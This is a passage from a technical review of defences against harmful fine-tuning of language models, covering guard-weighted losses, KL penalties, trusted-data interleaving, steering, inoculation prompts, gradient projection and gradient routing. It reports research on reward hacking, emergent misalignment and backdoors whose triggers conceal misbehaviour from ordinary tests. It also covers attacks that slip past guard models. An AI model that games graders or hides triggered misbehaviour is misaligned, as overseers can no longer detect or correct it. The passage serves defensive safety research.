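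An imperfect guard model harms STAR-DSS much less than it harms filtering. With the less accurate Llama Guard 3, 56.35% of responses were safe after filtering and 90.19% after STAR-DSS. The paper reports that safety depends on how many examples the guard misses, but this isn't clear from its four guards, since the one that missed the most gave the best AdvBench result. A guard can pass a whole response and still give many of its chunks a low score, which probably explains the difference.

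Chunk scores also make misleading endings less effective. The guard scores the earlier chunks before it reads the ending, so the ending can't raise their weights. When the researchers added such an ending to every harmful response, filtering led to 14.81% safe responses, compared with 84.62% for STAR-DSS. An attacker could try a harmless-sounding opening instead, which the guard does read before the harmful text. That attack reduced Deep Token's score to 0.96%, but STAR-DSS still scored 91.92%.

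Smaller chunks improve safety but take longer to score. In a test with the misleading ending, one-token chunks gave 86.92% safe responses and five-token chunks gave 82.88%. On eight GPUs, scoring 100 harmful examples took 1.92 minutes with one-token chunks and 0.43 minutes with five-token chunks. At those speeds, scoring 100,000 similar examples would take 32 hours with one-token chunks and about 7 hours with five-token chunks. The provider can store the scores and reuse them if it trains on the same file again.

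### How much the safety bound guarantees

*Shape it Up!* also offers a mathematical guarantee. Let $\mathrm{Harm}(\pi)$ be the chance that model $\pi$ gives a harmful response to a prompt drawn from some set. The theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta)\le \mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon}+\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the KL divergence of the trainee's whole responses from the reference's, averaged over the prompts, and $\delta$ is the guard's worst miss rate on a harmful chunk.

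A stronger result follows without any guard model. Pinsker's inequality says that if the KL divergence between two distributions is $\varepsilon$, the probability of any event can differ between them by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. A harmful response is such an event, so

$$\mathrm{Harm}(\pi_\theta)\le \mathrm{Harm}(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

This inequality holds for any trainee and reference, whatever the training method. The paper's proof derives it, then loosens the constant and adds the guard's miss rate to reach the theorem. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on whether training keeps $\varepsilon$ small.

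$\varepsilon$ can be at most $2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.02$ for a whole response to guarantee that the harmful share rises by no more than 10 percentage points. In a 200-token response, that is an average of 0.0001 per token.

The paper tries to show that a low training loss keeps $\varepsilon$ under control:

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\lambda\,\min_k(1-V_k)}$$

The problem is the smallest value of $1-V_k$. If the guard scores even one chunk at 0.999, the denominator is 0.0005, and an average loss of 1 guarantees only that $\varepsilon$ is at most 2,000. Pinsker's inequality then allows harm to rise by more than 3,000 percentage points, so the bound is vacuous. Such chunks are common, since Granite Guardian's scores stay near 1 throughout ordinary mathematics solutions.

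The training loss also measures KL divergence only along the customer's responses, but the theorem concerns responses the trainee writes itself, possibly to prompts unlike any in the file.

#### When the guard misses a chunk

A missed chunk shows the gap more directly. The balance equation above gives the probability at which a harmful token would settle if the reference model had assigned it a probability of 5%.

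| Guard's score for the harmful chunk | Token's final probability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.20 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.95 | Over 99.9% |

An uncertain guard score still limits the damage, which fits the good results with Llama Guard 3. A confident mistake removes nearly all the protection, because the score both raises the weight on imitation and lowers the KL penalty. A KL penalty on every token would continue to limit the trainee's drift, but it would also slow the learning of the customer's task.

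The miss rate $\delta$ doesn't help when the guard is confidently wrong. The guard always gives the same text the same score, so if one harmful chunk gets past it, the worst miss rate is 1 and the bound allows any amount of harm. An attacker who can test text on the guard could look for such chunks. Some attacks don't need them. The guard would probably pass every chunk of Qi and colleagues' obedience examples, and STAR-DSS would then be almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

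The experiments are therefore much better evidence for STAR-DSS than the theorem is. A provider can still use Pinsker's inequality by estimating $\varepsilon$ after training. To do this, it would sample the trainee's answers to a set of harmful prompts and compare the probabilities that the trainee and the reference give to those answers. A low estimate would bound the rise in harm on prompts of that kind, but not on prompts with an unknown trigger.

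### Guard models that score every token

STAR-DSS gets its scores by running an ordinary guard model on longer and longer pieces of text. Scoring the 380-token log-file response in five-token chunks takes 76 runs. The guard reads about 14,600 response tokens in total unless it reuses earlier computation.

Newer guard models can score every token in a single pass. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that judges complete responses and another, Stream, that adds a small classifier on top of the model to judge each token as it arrives. Stream comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and is modestly less accurate than the complete-response version.

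Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report that a guard with 0.8 billion parameters had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 83.6 on six English tests, 2.6 points above the 4-billion-parameter version of Stream. It needs 0.37 milliseconds per token on one H100 graphics processor while checking 64 responses at once. At that speed, 100,000 responses of 380 tokens would take about four hours. The comparison with STAR-DSS's seven hours on eight older processors is rough, because the texts and guard models differ, but it suggests that one-token weights no longer have to take much more computing time than a filter.

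These guards can judge the prompt and ignore the response, which matters for training. Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of their guard mostly did this. Given pairs of safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt, it judged only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. In its training data, 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without learning to recognize where harm begins.

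Using such a guard's scores as loss weights could make training less safe. The guard would give a low weight to a refusal of a harmful request, so the trainee would learn little from the provider's trusted examples. It might also give a high weight to the log-deletion paragraph, because the customer asked only for a function that summarizes logs. Lenin and colleagues improved the guard with 106,043 further responses, about half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe responses became harmful only partway through. A provider should run the same kind of paired test on any guard before using its scores as weights.

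Token-level guards can also differ from STAR-DSS in how they treat text after a harmful passage. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard to label every token from the start of the harm onward as unsafe, whereas STAR scores can rise again when the response returns to safe content. If the log-file response continued with more good code after the paragraph on hiding a break-in, HaloGuard's labels would suppress that code too. But a reassuring sentence at the end couldn't restore a high weight. For a customer whose files often mix good and bad text, the provider could use the guard only to find where the harm starts and score the later passages separately.

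## Holding the trainee near trusted behaviour

If a guard model passes every part of a harmful file, filters and token weights that rely on it have no effect. A safety-preserving regularizer can still help because it doesn't depend on identifying harmful examples. It adds a term to the loss, or trusted examples to the data, so that the trainee keeps more of its safe behaviour while it learns from the customer's data. But because it doesn't distinguish harmful training from harmless training, it may also limit how well the trainee learns the customer's task.

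Kaczér and colleagues measured both effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice. GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers to eight general questions, each asked in three formats, and to new questions on the training subject. Each score comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. For the same method and setting on the legal data, the paper reports 2.2% misaligned answers in one place and 3.0% in another.

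### Penalizing distance from the original model

A KL penalty adds the trainee's divergence from the original aligned model to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Kaczér and colleagues computed both terms on the customer's own text. With LoRA, the training program can get the reference probabilities by running an extra forward pass with the adapter switched off, so it doesn't need to store a second model.

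The table shows how the weight $\lambda$ affected the 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice.

| $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |

A weak penalty halved the broad misalignment without affecting what the model learned about medicine. A penalty strong enough to remove nearly all of it also limited that learning. That helps when the model is being taught bad advice, but the same penalty can block useful learning.

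Kaczér and colleagues showed this using arithmetic with redefined operators. In one version, plus and times swap meanings, so 4 + 2 equals 8. Plain fine-tuning reached 30% accuracy on this task, while fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 0%. On ordinary arithmetic, accuracy was 48.2% with the penalty and 37.0% without it.

The penalty depends on how far the trainee's probabilities move from the reference model's, not on what the text means. Suppose the reference model gives a probability of 1% to a dangerous dose in a medical answer and 1% to "8" as the answer to 4 + 2. If the trainee raises either probability to 90%, the KL divergence at that token is about 3.8. Raising a token's probability from 60% to 90% gives a divergence of only about 0.23. The penalty therefore discourages outputs to which the reference model gives a very low probability, and barely affects tasks that the reference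 model can almost do already.

A low starting score doesn't always mean the penalty will keep the model from learning a task. The untrained model answered none of the Faroese questions correctly, but after training it reached 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. The correct answers were phrases from a passage in the prompt, so the reference model may already have given the right words a reasonable probability. A provider could check this before training by measuring the reference model's loss on the customer's responses.

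#### Distance in feature space

LDIFS, a method originally designed to stop fine-tuned models from forgetting concepts, penalizes changes in the model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert a_\theta-a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $a$ joins the activations at every token into one long vector. Kaczér and colleagues used every fifth layer to save memory.

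LDIFS had almost no effect on misalignment, which averaged 18.8% over the four datasets both with and without it. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 1 made little difference, and the method didn't hinder learning of the altered arithmetic either. The penalty was probably too weak to constrain the model at any of these settings, so a much larger weight might still work.

### Mixing in trusted examples

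Interleaving spreads trusted examples evenly through the customer's data. It rewards safe behaviour on other text without directly penalising the model for learning the customer's responses. Kaczér and colleagues added 5%, or about 270 examples, of ordinary, harmless requests and answers from a public instruction dataset to each customer file. This reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's average misalignment from 18.8% to 2.2%, and the model still learned the altered arithmetic about as well as with plain fine-tuning.

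Adding more random examples made the model's answers incoherent more often. With 20% extra data, 33.4% of the legal model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 22.7% without interleaving. This may be partly because the public dataset's answers didn't match the model's own style. When the original model wrote the answers to the trusted requests instead, average incoherence with 5% extra data fell from 18.5% to 12.9%.

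#### Choosing examples by their loss gap

Some trusted examples counteract misalignment better than others. To find them, Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained several misaligned models and gave each candidate example the score

$$s=\frac{\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}-\ell_{\text{aligned}}}{\ell_{\text{aligned}}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\ell_{\text{aligned}}$ is the aligned model's average loss per token on the trusted answer, and $\bar\ell_{\text{mis}}$ is the average of the same loss over the misaligned models. A high score means that the answer is much harder to predict for a misaligned model than for an aligned one, so training on it should push the trainee away from misalignment.

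The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents very easy answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose it is 0.1 and there are three candidates:

| Trusted answer | Aligned loss | Average misaligned loss | Score without $\varepsilon$ | Score with $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest financial advice | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| An obscure historical fact | 2.00 | 2.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| A one-word reply | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.00 | 0.33 |

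Without the constant, the one-word reply would rank first because of a gap of only 0.04.

Many of the highest-ranked answers were refusals, which made the trainee less coherent. Kaczér and colleagues therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning. The remaining answers reduced misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by 94.3% on average. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test, so a provider wouldn't need to predict what kind of harmful data a customer might upload. Scoring 10,000 candidates would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, while 100 fine-tuning runs would take about 80.

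The evidence for the score is weaker in the larger model. With a 5% share of selected data, 4.5% of answers were misaligned, hardly better than the 5.2% with random data. Selection without the refusal filter was worse than random, at 11.3%. The amount of data mattered more. On the medical dataset, raising the selected share from 5% to 20% reduced misalignment from 7.9% to 1.2%.

The format of the trusted examples may also contribute to their effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few aligned examples could almost immediately reverse emergent misalignment, then traced most of the reversal to differences in response length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned again. A provider testing interleaving should match the length of its trusted answers to the customer's.

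#### Alternating between two datasets

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between blocks of training on safety data and blocks on customer data. The researchers first tested this alternation by itself on a Llama-2 model, using customer data that was 10% harmful. With 500 steps in each block, the model gave harmful answers to 46.0% of harmful requests, compared with 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps, which costs the provider less, the rate was 48.4%.

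They found that the weights drifted far during each block, probably toward a solution that suited only one of the datasets. Lisa limits this with a proximal term, a penalty on distance from the weights at the end of the previous block:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}(\theta)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{previous}}\rVert^2$$

The table gives averages over customer files with between 0% and 30% harmful data.

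| Method | Harmful answers | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation only | 46.1% | 95.2% |
| Proximal term only | 32.5% | 87.0% |
| Both (Lisa) | 39.6% | 94.8% |

The proximal term alone gave the safest model but lowered accuracy by about eight points, because it holds the weights near their starting point regardless of the customer's data. Adding safety data restored most of that accuracy but made the model somewhat less safe. Lisa took about 8% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. On school mathematics, it reduced Llama-2's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9% but raised Mistral-7B's from 24.3% to 28.0%, so its effect on accuracy is hard to predict for a new model.

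### Supplying the unwanted trait during training

Another approach is to give the trainee the unwanted trait temporarily, so that it doesn't have to change its weights to acquire it. Preventative steering does this with a persona vector, here the difference between the model's average activations under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt. During training, the program adds this vector $e$ to the activations $h$ at one layer:

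$$\tilde h=h+\alpha e$$

The provider removes the vector when training ends. Lambert explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose a harmful response requires an activation of 4 along the evil direction, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training has to change the weights until they produce the 4. If steering supplies 5, the weights only need to produce −1, so the model is left at −1 once the vector is removed. Real training won't reach such exact values, but the example shows why adding an evil direction during training can make the finished model less evil.

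With $\alpha = 5$, steering reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's misalignment by 96.6% on average, the largest reduction in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison.

#### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting uses an instruction instead of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

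The proposed explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Without the instruction, the trainee might give a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, so the upward push on that word is 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05.

Tan and colleagues greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets by training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They also weakened a backdoor without knowing its trigger by using an instruction that described evil behaviour only when an unusual token appeared. But the instruction had to describe the problem. For insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention the errors in the code gave no protection.

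Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest testing candidate instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that best brings out the unwanted behaviour. How strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour predicted how well it would work in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The prediction failed with a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. Small changes in wording also mattered. An instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution were correct reduced sycophancy much more than one to "respond" as if it were.

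### What each method preserves

The table averages Kaczér and colleagues' results over the four datasets. "Broad" means misaligned answers to general questions, and "narrow" means misaligned answers on the training subject. Both interleaving rows use 5% extra data.

| Method | Broad, 7B | Broad, 32B | Narrow, 7B | Narrow, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 30.3% | 35.7% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
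| LDIFS | 18.8% | – | 36.0% | – |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 5.2% | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 4.5% | 36.3% | 40.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 0.6% | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 4.5% | 34.6% | 31.7% |

Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected interleaving because it removes most of the broad misalignment and lets the model learn the narrow task. But the narrow task may itself be harmful. After selected interleaving, the smaller model still gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, about as many as with no defence. To avoid releasing a model that gives bad medical advice, a provider still has to filter or relabel the data.

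Inoculation worked much better in the larger model, perhaps because that model follows the evil instruction more fully. That explanation would fit Wichers and colleagues' finding about choosing instructions.

#### Reinforcement learning changes the ranking

Kaczér and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, using three runs per method. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66.33% to 90.66%. With preventative steering at $\alpha = 1$, accuracy ended at 66.00%, and at $\alpha = 5$ it fell to 38.33%.

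In supervised training, the responses are fixed, so the added vector can't make them worse. In reinforcement learning, the trainee writes its attempts with the vector active. If few of those attempts are correct, the trainee has few good examples to learn from.

The KL penalty reduced accuracy less, leaving it at 87.66% with a weight of 0.1, but a weight of 1 reduced it to 61.3%, below the untrained model's. Alternating reinforcement learning with batches of trusted examples gave 91.30% with 5% trusted data and 93.66% with 20%, and inoculation gave 91.00%. These results are for harmless problems, so they show how much each method reduces accuracy but not whether it prevents reward hacking.

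### Moving the penalty away from the response

Evidence is mixed on whether KL penalties reduce reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on rewards from a weak judge model, with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The trained models exploited the judge to a similar extent at every weight. The original model may already have given the exploiting answers a fair probability, in which case the penalty would do little to discourage them.

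*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) distinguishes answers that earn a reward legitimately from those that earn it by exploiting a flaw. The penalty holds the trainee near the reference model's mixture of the two, so it should help only if that mixture is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one experiment, training without the penalty made exploits rarer. Adding the penalty with a KL weight of 0.3 undid that improvement and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

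A penalty can apply to only part of what the model does. The previous section covered applying it to the chunks that a guard model flags. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) concentrates the penalty on a set of safety-related tokens and uses the ordinary loss for the whole answer. Other methods don't apply the penalty to task responses.

#### Penalizing drift on the prompt

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty only to the prompt:

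$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{prompt}}\mathrm{KL}_t$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is the divergence between the trainee's and the reference model's predictions at prompt token $t$. The trainee can then learn new responses freely, as long as it continues to predict the text of the task much as the original model did. On three tasks, the models exploited the reward less than 3% of the time, while ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%. Accuracy on the real task was the same or better.

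This seems to work because the trainee's internal representation of the task affects whether it cheats. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer reward hacking from one to the other, or reduce it. The penalty limits changes to this representation indirectly, by constraining the predictions the model computes from it. The penalty would probably be less useful if a trainee learned to cheat without changing how it represents the task.

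#### Penalizing drift under another system prompt

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, instead train the model under one system prompt and apply the KL penalty to its responses without a system prompt. They call this persona-preserving regularization. They propose that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so protecting the default should limit how far bad behaviour learned in training spreads.

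Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a grader it could fool by writing its own test function. The table shows results under the training prompt.

| Method | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| KL penalty on task responses | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% |

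The accuracy differences are uncertain because results varied by several points between runs, but the difference in reward hacking is clear. Inoculation's poor result contrasts with *Countdown-Code* (2026), where two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time when given the instruction and almost never once it was removed. A provider can't assume an instruction that worked on one task will work on another.

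Zhao and colleagues suspect that their penalty stops the model from discovering the exploit, so reinforcement learning never rewards it. When they instead fine-tuned the same model on examples of reward hacking, which demonstrate the exploit directly, the penalty largely confined the cheating to the training prompt but didn't prevent it. The model cheated 74.2% of the time under that prompt and 10.7% under others, compared with about 69% under both without the penalty.

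### Misalignment that remains out of sight

Confining bad behaviour to one context can make it harder to find. When Zhao and colleagues trained models with backdoors, their penalty made the models misbehave less when the trigger was absent, but about as often as before when it was present. This would help a customer who planted a backdoor, because the model would look safer in ordinary tests.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar problem with mixed data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, that rate was still 22.3%.

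Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that led it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when a request used a particular format. Without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler in 31% of tests with that format. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the models almost never did so unless a system prompt triggered the persona. The original instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona.

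Training on the model's own responses may reduce this problem. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the prompt was repeated at test time, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training responses, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Similar training helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

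Kaczér and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without the penalty lets the misalignment spread again. Soligo and colleagues explain that broad misalignment takes smaller weight changes than misalignment confined to one subject, and is a more stable solution. Ordinary training can therefore easily move the model there once the penalty is gone. A provider that lets customers continue training a model should keep the penalty on in every later run, and test the result with both general questions and prompts that resemble the customer's data.

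## Editing the gradient

A regularizer adds its own gradient to the customer's but leaves the customer's unchanged. If the gradient from harmful examples outweighs the regularizer's, the trainee still becomes less safe. The developer can avoid this by editing the customer's gradient before updating the weights. Gradient projection removes the part that opposes safety, and gradient routing controls which weights the update can change.

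### Removing the part that opposes safety

SafeGrad, the defence by Yi and colleagues, computes two gradients at every step. The user gradient $g_u$ comes from a batch of the customer's data. The alignment gradient $g_a$ is the gradient of the KL divergence between the original model and the trainee on a batch of trusted examples with harmful prompts. The original model is $P$ in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$, so this loss rises mainly when the trainee stops giving answers the original model would give, such as refusals.

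If the product $g_u\cdot g_a$ is negative, a step that helps with the customer's task would raise the alignment loss. SafeGrad then removes the opposing part of the user gradient and adds the alignment gradient:

$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{g_u\cdot g_a}{\lVert g_a\rVert^2}\,g_a, \qquad g_{\text{final}} = g_u' + \rho\,g_a$$

The weight $\rho$ is 1 by default. If the product is zero or positive, the user gradient stays as it is.

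Suppose the trainee has only two weights, the user gradient is (2, −3) and the alignment gradient is (1, 2). Their dot product is 2 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −4, so they conflict. The squared length of the alignment gradient is 5, so the projection adds 4/5 of the alignment gradient to the user gradient, which gives (2.8, −1.4). The dot product of this result with (1, 2) is zero, so to a first approximation a small step along it has no effect on the alignment loss.

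The table shows how much one step with learning rate $\eta$ would change the alignment loss. Simply adding the gradients works while the user gradient is small but fails when it grows.

| Method | Update direction | Change in alignment loss | Change if the user gradient is three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (2, −3) | +4η | +12η |
| Adding the two gradients | (3, −1) | −1η | +7η |
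| SafeGrad | (3.8, 0.6) | −5η | −5η |

This protection slows learning of the customer's task. In the example, a SafeGrad step lowers the customer's loss by 5.8η, compared with 13η for plain fine-tuning. These numbers only roughly describe real training, because Yi and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each weight's step separately.

#### Results with more harmful data

Yi and colleagues measured the conflict as a cosine, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine fell from 0.02 with no harmful data to −0.05 when a quarter of the customer's examples were harmful, and to −0.16 when all of them were. At −0.05, the part the projection removes is only 5% as long as the user gradient. But training took 1,000 steps, over which small changes in a consistent direction add up.

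They fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful test prompts that the model then answered unsafely. SafeInstr mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data.

| Method | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 25% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.8% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 44.5% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 37.5% |
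| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

SafeInstr did as well as SafeGrad when harmful examples were rare, so SafeGrad's projection matters most when a customer uploads many of them. Every method was about 94% accurate on film reviews.

Part of the improvement comes from the KL loss. When 20% of the data was harmful, SafeGrad's harmful score was 4.4% with the KL loss and 11.7% with the ordinary loss on trusted refusals. SafeInstr scored 32.7% with the same amount of trusted data. The projection may not account for the whole gap between 32.7% and 11.7%, because SafeGrad uses a batch of trusted examples at every step, whereas SafeInstr mixes 100 of them into 1,000 customer examples.

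SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, mainly because it also has to run the original model. With the ordinary loss, it used about twice as much.

Later comparisons disagree about how well SafeGrad works. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, it kept Llama-3.1-8B about as safe as before fine-tuning when 10% of the data was harmful. The attack success rate on one benchmark was 9.0%, compared with 9.5% for the original model. In *Surgery*, SafeGrad did worse than Lisa. The paper reports harmful scores for its own method that were on average 7.88 points lower than SafeGrad's and 5.46 points lower than Lisa's. The two papers used different models and graded answers with different classifiers, so a provider should compare the methods on its own model before choosing one.

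#### Harm that the projection leaves in place

The alignment gradient comes from only 100 trusted examples. If an update doesn't change the trainee's answers to them, the KL loss stays at zero and has no gradient, so SafeGrad has no alignment gradient to project against. The loss is always zero at the first step, when the trainee is still identical to the original model.

Suppose the trainee in the earlier example has a third weight that affects only prompts with a secret trigger. The user gradient is (2, −3, 4) and the alignment gradient is (1, 2, 0). Projection changes the user gradient to (2.8, −1.4, 4), so the trainee learns the backdoor at full strength. Qi and colleagues' "magic words" would probably get past SafeGrad this way, because the provider's trusted prompts wouldn't contain them.

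Yi and colleagues' tests don't show how well SafeGrad handles unfamiliar harm. The harmful training examples and the trusted examples came from the same dataset, and the test prompts came from an earlier version of it. This similarity may also explain why as few as 10 trusted examples were enough to keep the harmful score at 4.6%.

*Safety Anchor* restricted harmful fine-tuning to a very narrow, randomly chosen set of weight changes, and the model still became harmful in every trial. A defence that blocks weight changes in a few fixed directions therefore leaves many others open. SafeGrad has some advantage because it recalculates the alignment gradient at every step, so it can respond once the harm starts to affect the trusted prompts.

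Harmless data can also erode safety, as Qi and colleagues found, but with a cosine of 0.02 the projection usually has no conflict to remove. SafeGrad then works as an ordinary regularizer, through the added term $\rho\,g_a$.

Gradients can reveal some risks that a text filter would miss. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), He and colleagues selected 100 harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals. Fine-tuning on them raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same data.

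SafeGrad might remove part of such a gradient, but it compares only the batch's average gradient with the alignment gradient. If one example's gradient has a dot product of −4 with the alignment gradient and nine others have +0.5 each, the average is positive and the projection changes nothing. A provider that wants to find the bad example has to compute each example's gradient separately.

### Sending harmful updates to weights that can be deleted

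Gradient routing relies on a gatekeeper's labels instead of a trusted gradient. When the gatekeeper flags text as harmful, that text updates only a reserved part of the model, which the developer deletes after training.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They added extra neurons to some of a model's layers, directed the updates from flagged text to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. Their program blocked gradients at the layers' outputs, which changed the gradients that earlier layers received and still let flagged text update some weights that the developer would keep.

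Selective Gradient Masking, by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoids both problems by computing all the gradients normally and then setting those for the kept weights to zero. It reserves some neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) in every layer. The treatment of an example depends on its label:

| Label | Forward pass, which makes the prediction | Backward pass, which computes the gradients | Weights that change |
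|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Uses the whole model | Sets the kept weights' gradients to zero | Deletable only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | Uses the whole model | Normal | Both |
| Confidently harmless | Sets the deletable weights to zero | Normal | Kept only |

The examples confidently labeled harmless train the kept weights to work alone, as they must after the deletion. Otherwise, the model could come to depend on the deletable weights for ordinary text. When Cloud and colleagues deleted the reserved neurons from a 700-million-parameter model, its loss on general web text rose by 1.94, and they had to repair the damage with a little more training.

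#### How routing handles missed examples

A gatekeeper will label some harmful examples as uncertain, and these update the kept weights too. Cloud and colleagues proposed that most of what the model learns from these examples still ends up in the deletable part, an effect they call absorption. Training on flagged examples first builds useful features in the deletable part. Those features then help the model predict similar text that the gatekeeper missed, which leaves less error for the kept weights to correct.

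A model with two weights shows how this could work. Its output is $a+b$, where $a$ is kept and $b$ can be deleted, and training on harmful text moves the output toward 1. Both weights start at 0 and change in proportion to the remaining error, $1-a-b$. If the gatekeeper misses one harmful example in five, all five update $b$, but only the missed one updates $a$. The weights stop changing when $a+b=1$, with $b$ at about 5/6 and $a$ at about 1/6, so deleting $b$ reduces the output to about 1/6. With a filter, $a$ would be the only weight trained on the missed examples, and with enough training it would reach 1.

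Absorption can extend to related subjects. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed only the word "California" to one position in its internal activations. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" were also strongly associated with that position.

Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. After training, they turned off all masking and measured how large a gradient each new story produced, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish stories mostly affected the deletable weights, and English stories the kept ones. This is what absorption predicts for a Spanish story that the gatekeeper misses.

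But the kept weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger from English. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these gradients may matter more than their size. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports no strong separation in exploratory tests with small models and describes its evidence for absorption as weak. The mechanism is plausible, but gradient sizes alone don't establish it.

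The evidence that missed examples do less damage is stronger. When Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. With a filter, the figure would be 100%, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. The percentage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

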